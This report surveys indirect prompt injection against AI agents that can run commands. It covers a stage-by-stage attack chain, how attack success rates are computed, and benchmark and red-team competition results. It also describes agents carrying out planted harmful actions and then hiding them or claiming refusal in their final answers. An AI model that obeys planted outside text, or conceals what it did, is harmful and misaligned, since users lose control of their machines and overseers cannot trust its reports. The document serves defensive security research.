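# Can an outside message make an AI agent run an attacker's commands? The evidence on end-to-end attacks

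## What the attack is and the stages it passes through

Indirect prompt injection is an attack on software that relies on a language model. An outsider puts instructions in something the software will later read, such as an email, a web page, a bug report or a file in a code repository, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. If the software can run commands on a computer, the outsider may be able to choose those commands without a password or a direct connection to the computer. Researchers have studied this weakness since 2022 and have shown parts of the attack working many times. It is harder to establish how often the whole attack succeeds, from the outsider's message to the execution of their command, and whether it succeeds outside the laboratory.

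### Agents that run commands

An agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling a tool, reading the result, and calling another until the task is finished. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, adds that an agent, unlike a plain chatbot, keeps track of its situation over many turns and changes its surroundings through its tools. Some tools only fetch things, such as a web page, an email or a list of files. Others have effects, such as sending a message or deleting a file. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) describes the fetching tools as the attacker's way in and the tools with effects as the target, and accepts only the user's request as a trusted statement of what the agent should do.

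The command-execution tool (also called "shell access") lets an agent run commands on a computer. It has the widest reach of the tools with effects because a command can start almost anything the computer can do. Developers grant it when the work requires it. A coding agent, for example, has to run a project's tests to find out whether its change works. OpenAI describes its coding agent, Codex, as reviewing code, running commands and using development tools.

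The commands usually run with the permissions of whoever started the agent. GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, states in *Security considerations for editor extensions and CLI tools* that its own agents run without isolation on a user's machine. Their file tools are limited to the project's repository, but the shell commands they run can reach files anywhere on the machine. These commands can also make network requests and read nearly all the session's environment variables, where programmers often keep access keys.

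### Why planted text can work as an instruction

*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) credits Simon Willison with coining the name "prompt injection" in September 2022. At that time the attacker was normally the user, who typed something that made a chatbot break its rules. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, in which an outsider places instructions in material that the model retrieves while working for somebody else. The paper demonstrated the attack on Bing's chat assistant and on code-completion systems, and listed email as one delivery route. Those products are long out of date, but the definition has changed little. *Blocking at the Boundary* (2026) adds that the resulting actions use permissions the agent already has, so the outsider does not need to break into anything.

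Willison's name alludes to SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a command on the site's database. Programmers can reliably prevent it by sending the command and the typed text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why this does not work for language models. A language model receives one stream of text and predicts the next token, meaning the next word or piece of a word, and nothing in that process separates instructions from data. Developers can label the outside material or train the model to give it less weight. These methods make an attack less likely to work, but they cannot guarantee that it fails, because the distinction they add is not built into the technology.

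The loop makes matters worse because everything the agent reads goes into the same history as the user's request. *Who Pays the Price?* (2026) identifies this mixing as the property that the attack exploits. Chu gives the intended order of trust as developer, operator, user, and lastly the environment, which includes web pages and incoming mail. But in practice, most agents treat content from the environment as highly trustworthy.

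David C prefers to think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that an outsider can trick into using privileges the outsider lacks. The resulting advice is not to give privileged tools to an agent that reads email from strangers. But people often want an agent so that it can read strangers' messages and act on them.

### From the message to the machine

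In an invented example, a small firm uses an agent to sort its inbox. The agent reads new messages, files the attachments in folders and drafts replies. It also has a command-execution tool, which makes moving and converting files easier. A stranger sends an ordinary-looking enquiry that also asks the agent to run a command that creates an empty file. The file would do no harm, but its appearance would prove that the firm's computer had run a command chosen by a stranger.

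The attack chain from the email to the empty file is a series of stages that must all succeed. The stranger places the message, the agent reads it, the model acts on it, the model proposes the command, the command passes any permission check, the command runs, and it has its effect. Brodt and colleagues instead use seven stages borrowed from malware analysis, including spreading to other systems and surviving after the session ends, and they caution that attackers can skip or merge stages. In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) give a model close to this one for a single command. Outside text enters the agent's context, the model proposes an action, and a gate allows it, blocks it or refers it to a person. If the tool then runs, the testers check what it did.

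**Placing the message.** The attacker has to put the message somewhere the agent will read it. Anyone can send a message to an inbox. A website allows less. In the *WASP* tests (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025), the attacker could post an issue or a comment, like any member of the public, but could not redesign the page or edit other people's posts. Error logs are a less obvious route. Shah (2026) points out in *LogJack* that programs often copy a user's input into their error logs, so anyone who can trigger an error can put text in front of an agent that reads those logs. Spam filters, closed comment sections and rules about who may write to an agent stop the attack at this stage.

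Whether a message counts as an attack can also depend on the sender's role. *MetaPI* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) separates bystanders, whose text the agent happens to come across, from participants, whose text the task needs. A supplier who sends the firm an invoice is a participant and may set the amount on it, so a changed amount is not in itself an injection. Participants become attackers when they try to decide something they have no authority over. No supplier has the authority to pick commands for a customer's computer, so a planted command is an attack whichever role the sender has.

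For the attack to work, the agent must read the planted text, which it may never open. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) asked an agent about the week's meetings and put the planted instruction in the results of a contact search. The agent looked at the calendar, answered and stopped without searching the contacts. That run would count as a failed attack, although the model had not resisted anything. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) raises a similar doubt about tests in which the planted text appears only after the agent clicks a link, since an agent may seem to resist only because following the instruction is too much work.

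**Acting on it.** Once the text is in the model's context, the model may ignore it, point it out to the user, refuse it or follow it. Defenses at this stage include training the model and filtering out suspicious text beforehand. In one of Shah's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged the planted instruction in 115 of 160 trials and never produced the attacker's exact command. In 31 trials, however, it proposed a different command that the test classed as dangerous. The attacker had not chosen those commands, so they do not count as the attack succeeding, but they would still worry a user.

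**Proposing the command.** A model that starts to follow the attacker's instructions must still produce the right command, perhaps after several preparatory steps, and can get it wrong. When Evtimov and colleagues tested agents that browse websites, the agents started to follow the planted text in 16 to 86% of cases, depending on the set-up, but reached the attacker's goal in only 0 to 17%. Much of this gap arose because the agents weren't skilled enough to finish the attack. The models dated from early 2025, and agents have become far more capable since, so the gap is a poor guide to what would happen now. Developers can also stop the attack at this stage by not giving the agent a tool for running commands.

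**Passing the permission check.** Many agents have a check between proposing an action and taking it. This can be an approval prompt, which asks the user to confirm, or tool-call authorisation, in which something outside the model allows, blocks or refers each action. Anthropic offers both in its coding agent, Claude Code. In manual mode, the agent asks before running commands that can modify the system, but runs a built-in set of read-only commands without asking. In automatic mode, a second model reviews actions in the user's place and blocks those it classes as unsafe. In the inbox example, the attack ends at this stage if the employee notices that the command has nothing to do with sorting mail and declines it. It continues if the employee clicks "yes" out of habit, or if an earlier approval already covers the command.

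**Running.** An approved command can still fail for ordinary reasons, such as a missing program. It may also run inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and credentials it can reach. OpenAI distinguishes the sandbox, which determines what Codex can technically do when it runs a command, from the approval policy, which determines when Codex must ask first. The sandbox can therefore block an approved command from reaching a file it needs.

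**Having an effect.** The attack reaches this stage if the empty file appears. More serious effects, listed in GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections*, include exposing access tokens or confidential files and running code without the user's explicit consent. By then it is too late for prevention, and Microsoft warns in Visual Studio Code's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* that stopping a request does not reverse commands that have already finished.

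The machine an agent runs on affects whether anyone can stop the attack and what the attack exposes. On a user's own computer, the user may be there to refuse a strange command, and a successful attack exposes their files and accounts. Some projects also run agents on build servers, which automatically test and publish software, and nobody is there to answer an approval prompt. GitLab warns that its command-line agent approves tool calls automatically when it runs unattended, and recommends using an isolated environment in that case. A build server often holds the credentials for publishing the project, so an attacker's command there could alter software that other people install.

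### Partial results and end-to-end success

An attack succeeds end to end when every stage works and the outsider's command runs. If the model agrees to run the command but the command never runs, the attack has only partly succeeded. Both outcomes are worth measuring, but "success" often refers to different stages in different published figures.

Zhao and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the planted text changed what the agent did (*A*) and the attacker's concrete goal came about (*M*). They score each condition 1 or 0 for every run, and success is the product *A* × *M*. The *A* term is needed because agents sometimes do damage with no attacker present. When Shah gave Llama 3.3 70B logs that contained no attack, the model still proposed a dangerous command in 22 of 50 trials.

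*I Think, Therefore I Attack* (2026) uses a similarly strict rule. Each of its 1,200 runs started in a fresh environment, and a reviewer read every transcript and counted a success only if the agent had completed the attacker's objective. The reviewer also noted whether the agent's final answer mentioned the planted text, because a user who reads only that answer may not learn of it otherwise. *ASPI* (2026), by contrast, counts an attack as successful even if the agent carries out only some of its steps. Shah reports "execution" rates as high as 86.2%, but the test intercepted every command before it could run, so those rates cover what models proposed and exclude the effect of any permission check or sandbox.

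### Four settings, from simulation to real attacks

Evidence also differs in how closely the test setting resembles ordinary use. Simulated tests are the least realistic. AgentDojo, which Wang and colleagues call the most popular benchmark for indirect prompt injection, has 97 ordinary tasks in four simulations that exist only in a computer's memory. Such tests are easy to run and repeat, and let researchers compare many models under the same conditions. But a simulated inbox has no real mail system behind it, and whether an attack works can depend on details of accounts, logins and delivery.

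Researchers can instead set up a live agent of their own. Zhao and colleagues ran the agent OpenClaw on a rented virtual machine, with working test accounts for email and chat and a cryptocurrency wallet holding a small balance. This let them check directly whether a message was sent or a transfer completed. The effects are real, but the researchers still choose the permissions, write the attack and decide what the agent is doing when it reads the planted text. Most proofs of concept (demonstrations that an attack can work) on shipped products are also tests of this kind, because the person demonstrating usually owns the machine. Zhao and colleagues caution that their test bed cannot replace long-term measurement across different organisations.

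Researchers have much less of that choice when they test agents that other organisations run, because the organisation has already decided what its agent may read, which credentials it holds and who must approve its commands. A successful attack shows that the organisation's actual configuration was vulnerable. But the attacker is still a researcher, who normally stops at a harmless effect.

Only attacks by real outsiders show that people with something to gain use the method and that it works for them. These attacks are also the hardest to count, because failed attempts rarely leave a public record and victims may not notice successful ones. Tallies that combine them with researchers' demonstrations need careful reading. Brodt and colleagues analyse thirty-six "prominent studies and real-world incidents" together. In the abstract, they report that at least twenty-one of these passed through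 four or more of their stages, but in the introduction they report at least fifteen. Both figures include researchers' demonstrations, so neither is a count of real attacks alone.

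## What a success rate measures

An attack success rate is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts. Testers decide what counts as a success, what counts as an attempt, and which obstacles stand between the outsider's message and the command, so the same model can have very different rates. Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, has produced two for Claude Opus 4.5. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 0.5% of attempts against this model succeeded. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single "very strong" attack from a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded 4.7% of the time. Much of the gap is probably because the competition's figure includes every attempt, even weak ones, by participants of mixed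 experience.

### The chance of passing every stage

An attack has to pass the stages of the chain in order, so its chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. With the stages grouped into four, the formula is:

P(success) = P(read) × P(obeyed | read) × P(permitted | obeyed) × P(runs | permitted)

The vertical bar means "given that", so P(obeyed | read) is the chance that the model proposes the outsider's command, given that the agent has read the message.

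Suppose, for illustration, that the small firm's inbox agent opens 50% of the stranger's messages and proposes the planted command for 10% of those it opens. The permission check allows 30% of those commands, and 80% of the permitted commands run properly. The chance of end-to-end success is then 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.012, or 1.2% per message. If the firm tightens the permission check so that it allows only 3% of commands, the chance falls to 0.12%, although the model follows planted instructions as often as before.

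Researchers who tested this invented agent could report several other rates, depending on which stages they included:

| Test design | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Every stage as in ordinary use | 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.8 | 1.2% |
| The agent always reads the message | 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.8 | 2.4% |
| It always reads the message, and approval is automatic | 0.1 × 0.8 | 8% |
| It always reads the message, and a proposed command counts as success | 0.1 | 10% |

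All four rates would be correct, but only the top one is the chance that a message sent to this firm leads to a command running.

Multiplying factors from different studies works only if each study measured its stage under the conditions that the earlier stages produce. For instance, users might refuse 97% of suspicious commands in a study of approval prompts, yet refuse far fewer when the agent presents the command as a normal part of the task. An attacker can also choose a harmless-looking command that both the model and the user are more likely to accept, which raises two factors at once.

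### Repeated attempts

An outsider who can send one message can usually send more. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the chances of the next. All *n* attempts then fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Attacks on the 13 models in Gray Swan's competition succeeded at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%, depending on the model. At 0.5%, an attacker with 100 independent attempts would have about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once. At 8.5%, ten independent attempts would give about a 59% chance.

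The success rate rises more slowly over repeated attempts than it would if the attempts were independent. The Decoder reports that the rate against Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 4.7% for one attempt to 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rate would be 38% for ten and 99% for 100.

One likely reason is that some cases are much harder than others, which an average success rate doesn't show. For example, two sets of tests could both have an average success rate of 10% per attempt. If every case in the first set has a 10% chance at each attempt, the attacker will have succeeded in about 88% of cases after 20 attempts. If a tenth of the cases in the second set always succeed and the rest never do, the attacker will still have succeeded in only 10% of cases after 20 attempts.

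*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect in jailbreaks, in which users try to make a model comply with harmful requests. The researchers gave Llama 2 models 100 such requests and varied how randomly the models chose each word. The chance that a single response complied stayed near 20% at all but the highest levels of randomness. But the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose with randomness, because more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one.

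Attempts can also depend on one another. An attacker who sees why a message failed can write a better one, which raises the next attempt's chance of success. A user who notices a strange message may block the sender, making later attempts less likely to work. When an attacker sends the same message to many agents, those agents may share a setting that stops all the attempts or lets all of them through.

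The average number of successes equals the number of attempts times the average success rate (*n* × *p*), whether or not the attempts are independent. Dependence changes how far the actual number is likely to stray from that average. An attacker who sends one message to each of 10,000 agents, with an average success rate of 0.5%, should expect about 50 successes. A rate that looks small for one user can therefore matter to a company whose agents read thousands of outside messages a day.

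A comparison of success rates can be meaningless if it counts several attempts as one. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a paper that reported an 89% success rate for its new jailbreak method and 31% for an older one. The researchers drew 392 responses to each request with the new method and picked the most promising, but drew only one with the older method. If each response had only a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 would succeed about 98% of the time, so the comparison could not show which method was better.

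### What the attacker knows and what the agent may do

Participants in Gray Swan's competition had much more information than most outsiders would. Dziemian and colleagues showed them the whole conversation up to the point of attack, including which tools the agent had used, and told them the exact action they had to cause. A real attacker might have to guess whether the agent has a command-execution tool. The organisers also placed the participants' text in the conversation, so the agent was certain to read it, which sets P(read) to 1 in the formula.

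The requested action also matters. The organisers chose harmful actions close to the agent's existing work, such as adding a backdoor (a hidden way in) to a program while fixing a bug. They left for later the question of how less related actions would change the results. A coding agent routinely runs commands, so a planted command may stand out less in its work than in the work of an agent that sorts mail.

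Automatic approval removes an obstacle that might have stopped the attack. In their tests of OpenClaw without added defenses, Zhao and colleagues let proposed actions through unless the installation's existing restrictions blocked them. This is a sensible way to measure what the model does and what follows from it. It would overstate the risk to users who check each command carefully, but not to those who have turned approval prompts off. When they added a permission check, they counted actions referred to a person as intercepted, which amounts to assuming that the person always refuses. Attacks would succeed more often against users who approve requests out of habit.

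Attack success rates for the same model can differ greatly between working environments, so a result from one can be very misleading about another. VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the model's safety tests, 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment produced no successes. When the model operated a graphical desktop with extended reasoning switched on, one attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt the figure was 78.6%. Additional safeguards lowered the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%.

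### Fixed and adaptive attacks

The simplest way to test an agent is to use a fixed list of prewritten attacks. These are easy to repeat and let developers check whether a new version of an agent does better than the last. However, developers may have built their defenses with those attacks in mind, and a real attacker can try others. Adaptive attacks account for this because the attacker revises them in response to the particular model or defense.

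In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to bypass 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection, with success rates above 90% for most of them. Most of these defenses had shown attack success rates near zero in their original tests.

In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li kept the scenarios, models and scoring the same and changed only how many rounds counted. The attacker was a language model that read the agent's earlier responses and changed its approach, while the agent had no memory of earlier rounds. The attacks succeeded 0 to 1% of the time when only the first round counted, and 8.3 to 19.0% over 15 rounds.

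Some of that increase would have occurred without adaptation. A 1% chance repeated independently 15 times gives about a 14% chance of at least one success, which is within the range Jain and colleagues found. Their comparison therefore measures the combined effect of persistence and adaptation. To separate the two, researchers would need to compare 15 adaptive rounds with 15 attempts that ignore the agent's responses.

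An adaptive test is also only as strong as the attacker who runs it. Jain and colleagues pooled the results of three attacking models and found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best single model had found. Earlier, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues defeated thirteen defenses for image classifiers, even though the designers had tried to test them adaptively. A low success rate under adaptive attack is much better evidence than a low rate on a fixed list of attacks, but a more skilful attacker may still do better.

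### Deciding what counts as success

In *LivePI*, an attack counts as successful if the planted text influenced the run and the attacker reached the goal. Zhao and colleagues have a language model, GPT-5.3, judge this from the record of each run. Where the goal involves a concrete change, the researchers also inspect evidence such as sent emails, altered security settings or script logs. These checks catch cases where the agent reports an action it never took or leaves a command that ran out of its final answer.

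When a test relies on text alone, researchers have to infer what would have happened. ToolEmu, an early benchmark, uses a language model to simulate the tools' responses, which is much faster than setting up real tools. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) note in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* that human reviewers judged only 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu identified to be real risks.

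Judges make mistakes, and the mistakes matter most when successful attacks are rare. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected measured rate as:

measured rate = TPR × *α* + FPR × (1 − *α*)

Here *α* is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge labels as successes, and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly labels as successes. If the true rate is 1% and the judge correctly labels 95% of successes but mislabels 2% of failures, the measured rate is about 2.9%, and roughly two-thirds of the recorded successes are false. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. The measured rates are 60% and 46% because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems.

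Some tests also require the attack to stay hidden. In most scenarios of Gray Swan's competition, the agent had to carry out the harmful action and then give a final answer that did not reveal it. A program checked the action, and a language model scored the answer. Dziemian and colleagues report that attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the action check about 16% of the time, and about 53% of those also passed the answer check, for an overall success rate of 8.5%. A user whose agent has just run a stranger's command would probably want the 16% figure, because the harm may be done before the final answer appears. *LivePI* does not require the attack to stay hidden, so its rates and the competition's measure different things.

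### Choosing the denominator

Participants in the competition could try an attack and see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging. After removing duplicates, the organisers counted 271,588 attempts, of which 67,634 were submitted and 8,648 succeeded. The success rate is therefore 3.2% of all attempts, or 12.8% of submissions. Dziemian and colleagues used all attempts for their main results, which is reasonable if failed attempts have consequences for the attacker. If an attacker can practise privately on a copy of the agent and send only the best message, the rate among submissions may be more relevant.

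A success rate can also measure the share of scenarios in which anyone succeeded. Participants succeeded at least once against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%), although only 0.5% of their attempts succeeded. A developer looking for weaknesses needs the 35% figure, because each of those 13 scenarios has at least one working attack.

Averages also depend on how many cases of each kind a benchmark contains. Zhao and colleagues report an overall rate of 10.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, counting each of their 169 cases equally. Weighting the five groups of delivery routes equally would give about 30%, because the routes that worked best had the fewest cases. One of those groups, links to code repositories, had only four cases. An attack with a true success rate of 50% would succeed in all four about one time in sixteen. The researchers warn against treating this result as a precise estimate.

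A success rate of zero can be equally uncertain. Li and colleagues ran twelve models on 50 cases from InjecAgent, a benchmark for indirect prompt injection. Every attack failed against ten of the models, but the 95% confidence interval for the attack success rate on each still reached 7%.

Three of the models that scored zero on InjecAgent (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) had attack success rates of 100% on AgentDojo, which also tests indirect prompt injection. Li and colleagues attribute the 100% to highly capable agents following every instruction they meet, including planted ones, but that does not explain why the same agents ignored the instructions in InjecAgent. They calculated the AgentDojo rate by subtracting its security score from one. If that score was already the rate of successful attacks, the correct figure is 0%. Until somebody checks this, the result is weak evidence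 about the models.

### Why a laboratory rate can be too high or too low

A laboratory success rate is often higher than the rate to expect in ordinary use. The attacker in the test knows what the agent is doing, the agent is sure to read the message, and there may be nobody to refuse the command. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn, not a measure of how often attacks happen in the real world. Most tests also run in isolated environments. Li and colleagues reviewed 40 safety benchmarks for agents and classed 34 as sandboxed and only one as live, meaning that its agents dealt with real-world systems.

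Calling the competition's success rates an "upper bound" is too strong if the attacker is determined. The rates average over unskilled participants and failed experiments, and most scenarios excluded attacks that the agent's final answer revealed. A real attacker can keep trying, use the best known attack, and look for the situation in which an agent is weakest. In the tests by Jain and colleagues, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 8.3% of the time overall but 60% of the time in one scenario, with a 95% confidence interval of 36 to 80%.

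The invented inbox agent shows how one laboratory result can either overstate or understate the risk in ordinary use. The attack succeeded 8% of the time in a test where the agent always read the message and approval was automatic, but a single message in ordinary use had only a 1.2% chance. If an attacker improves the message so that the model obeys it 40% of the time instead of 10%, and the other stages stay the same, each message has a 4.8% chance. That is still below the laboratory rate, but ten independent attempts give the attacker about a 39% chance of running a command on the firm's computer.

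## Benchmarks and red-teaming competitions

Researchers test agents against planted instructions in two main ways. In a benchmark, they run the same prepared set of attacks on each agent. In a red-teaming competition, they set up the scenarios and invite people to write the attacks. (Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses.) Both methods have produced successful attacks on leading models, with success rates from under 1% to more than 80%.

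### Planted guidance in coding editors

The highest rates come from AIShellJack, a system for testing code editors with built-in AI agents. *Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used it on Cursor and GitHub Copilot, running 314 attacks, each meant to make the agent run a particular command. The commands came from an open-source library that security teams use to check their monitoring tools, and they cover 70 techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of methods that real attackers use. Some only gather facts about the machine, while others create a user account, disable a security service or send files elsewhere.

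For each test, a script opened the editor with a real open-source project and a rule file in which the researchers had planted the attack. Developers write or download rule files to tell an agent how to work on a project, for example which naming conventions to follow. The script asked the agent to refactor the project (reorganise its code without changing what it does) according to the rules. It then gave the agent up to three minutes and logged every command.

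In Cursor's automatic mode, which chooses the model itself, the attacks succeeded 66.9 to 84.1% of the time across five projects. On one of these projects, Liu and colleagues also compared editors and models:

| Editor | Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Chosen automatically | 83.4% |
| Cursor | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |
| Cursor | Claude Sonnet 4 | 69.1% |
| GitHub Copilot | Claude Sonnet 4 | 52.2% |
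| GitHub Copilot | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.1% |

Of the two named models, Gemini was more vulnerable in Cursor but less vulnerable in Copilot, so the results do not show which is more vulnerable overall.

A program counted an attack as successful if the logged commands at least partially matched the expected one. The researchers checked 339 results by hand and found that the program identified successful attacks with 99.1% accuracy. But only 89.6% of the successful attacks had carried out the whole intended action. If that share held for every editor and project, attacks would have carried out the whole action about 37 to 75% of the time.

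The first of two assumptions that push these rates up is automatic approval. Liu and colleagues set both editors to run every command without asking, so no user had a chance to object. They argue that many developers work this way, and the setting also let them automate 2,826 tests. The experiment did not measure how much lower the rates would be for developers who check each command.

The second assumption is that the developer has already imported the attacker's file. Rule files exist to instruct the agent, so an agent that obeys one is normally doing what the developer wants, unlike an agent that obeys a stranger's comment in a bug report. The rates therefore describe the danger after a developer has adopted a stranger's rules, and they are poor evidence about attacks through text in an email or on a web page.

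The developer's request made little difference. In a smaller test with 20 attacks, 15 succeeded when the request mentioned the rule file, and 18 or 19 succeeded when it did not. The researchers think this is because the editors look for such files themselves. The wording of the attack mattered much more. Two rewordings cut successes to zero and one out of 20, while two others left them at 17 and 19. A benchmark that used one of the weak wordings would have made the same editor look almost immune.

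### The Gray Swan competition

In a competition, many people write the attacks, so the results don't depend on one person's wording. Dziemian and colleagues report that a Gray Swan competition drew 464 participants over three weeks in late 2025 and offered $40,000 in prizes. Participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 0.5% to 8.5% succeeded, depending on the model.

The organisers wrote 41 scenarios. Each one specified the user's task, where the attacker could write, and the harmful action the attacker had to cause. Eighteen involved agents with general tools such as email or shopping, 15 coding agents, and eight agents that operate a graphical interface. The final results leave out four scenarios from a trial round. Participants did not know which model they were attacking, because the website showed each person different made-up names for the models.

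Attacks succeeded 2.51% of the time against coding agents, 3.13% against agents using graphical interfaces, and 4.82% against agents using general tools. The organisers built the coding scenarios from real open-source projects and transcripts of real coding sessions. They suggest that the coding attacks were easier to resist because these scenarios looked more like the models' safety training. The coding rate may also be the most realistic of the three, because the other scenarios had more simulated parts.

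The coding rate combines scenarios that asked for a harmful command with scenarios that asked for a harmful change to the program, which might run only later or on somebody else's computer. The published 95% confidence interval of 2.41% to 2.62% is probably too narrow for predicting what other attackers would achieve. A few skilled participants produced a large share of the successes, and a different few might have done much better or worse.

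For every model, successes rose roughly in a straight line with the number of attempts. The line would have flattened if participants had been using up a small stock of weaknesses. For several models, successes rose faster between about 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because someone had found an effective method and begun to reuse it.

The straight line is less alarming than it looks because the organisers removed only exact duplicates, so a participant could score again by changing a few words of a successful attack. Attackers kept succeeding for as long as they kept trying, but they were not necessarily finding new weaknesses.

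Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for a single turn, mainly because participants knew a lot about the conversation and the action they had to cause. The organisers had also asked some companies to switch off filters that normally screen for attacks. The bound applies only to a single turn because each agent responded once, although it could call several tools in that response. The competition did not test attackers who build up to a harmful action over several exchanges.

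Gray Swan had run a similar competition before. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou reports that participants got every agent tested to break its rules, with about one violation in every 25 conversations. Gray Swan gives success rates of 1.47% to 6.49% across models. These are close to the rates in the later competition, but the scenarios and scoring had changed, so comparing them cannot show whether agents became safer.

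### Attacks that work on several models

An attacker often does not know which model an agent runs on. To find out how much this matters, Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks from the competition on all 13 models, plus two that had not taken part. The share that worked ranged from 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 53% on Qwen3 VL 235B. These rates are much higher than the competition's because every attack in the set had already worked on at least one model.

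Attacks that worked on more resistant models often worked on less resistant ones, but the reverse was rare. The 44 attacks in the set that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44 to 81% of the time, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Claude Opus 4.5. An attacker who doesn't know which model the target uses should therefore practise on the most resistant one available, so keeping the choice of model secret gives a company only limited protection.

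Some attacks also worked across many tasks with only small changes. One participant wrote 63 successful versions of a single template, which together worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. This suggests that the models share a weakness in how they follow instructions. It also means that an attacker does not need a new attack for each target.

When the researchers repeated successful attacks on the same models, many failed, though at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models. The competition ran each attack only once, so some recorded successes were partly luck, and some failed attacks would have worked on another try.

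More capable models were not reliably safer. Across the competition, the correlation between a model's score on a hard science test and its attack success rate was −0.31, which is weak and not statistically significant. Attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% against Kimi K2, although the two models had similar science scores. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that the developer's training methods matter more than general ability.

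### Automated attacks on newer agents

*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) simulates more than 50 services, such as Gmail, PayPal and GitHub, across 14 areas of work. An attacking agent was given a harmful goal, and it planted instructions meant to bring that harm about. A program then checked the simulated service to see whether the harm had happened. The attacking agent had up to ten rounds and used each result to improve its next attempt.

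The attacking agent practised on an agent running GPT-5.1. Chen and colleagues selected attacks that had worked and replayed them unchanged on eight other combinations of agent software and model. The results below cover 1,998 tasks in which the user was honest and the attacker was an outsider:

| Agent software | Model | All 14 areas | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | GPT-5.5 | 17.7% | 7.9% |
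| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.2% | 56.0% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-OSS-120B | 28.5% | 15.7% |
| OpenClaw | GPT-5.2 | 35.6% | 65.3% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-5.4 | 40.0% | 62.2% |
| OpenClaw | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.7% | 9.5% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-5.2 | 46.7% | 79.3% |
| Google ADK | Gemini 3 Pro | 55.7% | 77.9% |

The text of the paper calls Claude Code the most robust agent, but its own results give OpenClaw with GPT-5.5 a lower overall rate.

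These rates would overstate an ordinary attacker's chances, because the researchers kept only attacks that had already worked on one agent. A determined attacker could succeed more often, because nobody adapted the attacks to the eight agents in the table. How the attacks were written mattered, since almost all of the agents refused when the researchers simply told them to carry out the harmful goals.

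DTap and the competition gave conflicting results for coding. Coding agents had the lowest attack success rate in the competition, but five of the eight combinations in DTap were more vulnerable in coding than overall. One possible reason is that DTap's attacker could plant text in more places. As well as using emails and web pages, it could alter the descriptions of an agent's tools or the agent's "skills", which are packages of instructions that a user installs.

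Skills resemble the rule files in AIShellJack and had a similar effect. Attacks through skills succeeded 83.3% of the time against GPT-5.4, compared with 22.2% for attacks in emails, web pages and other outside content. For Claude Code the rates were closer, at 27.8% and 19.7%. The skill rates all look like fractions of 18, so they may rest on very few cases, and this comparison also includes tasks in which the user was the attacker. Still, both studies suggest that agents trust material more when it looks like part of their own set-up. Outsiders can reach that material only if a user installs or imports something.

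The software around the model seems to matter too. With GPT-5.2, attacks succeeded 46.7% of the time in OpenAI's software and 35.6% in OpenClaw. Chen and colleagues attribute the lower rate to OpenClaw's design. Another explanation is that the attacker had practised on OpenAI's software, so its attacks fitted that software better.

Chen and colleagues also found agents that carried out a harmful action and then refused to do it. This happened often with OpenAI's and Google's software, possibly because both tend to start several tool calls at once. A test that checked only the final answer for a refusal would count such an attack as failed, although the command had already run.

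Later benchmarks have also found successful attacks. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) comes closest to the case of an outsider writing to a coding agent. It tested 30 attacks hidden in emails, files and web pages, of which seven succeeded against Codex (23.3%) and five against Claude Code (16.7%). That difference is too small to show which agent is safer, and the true rate for either could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to more than 30%.

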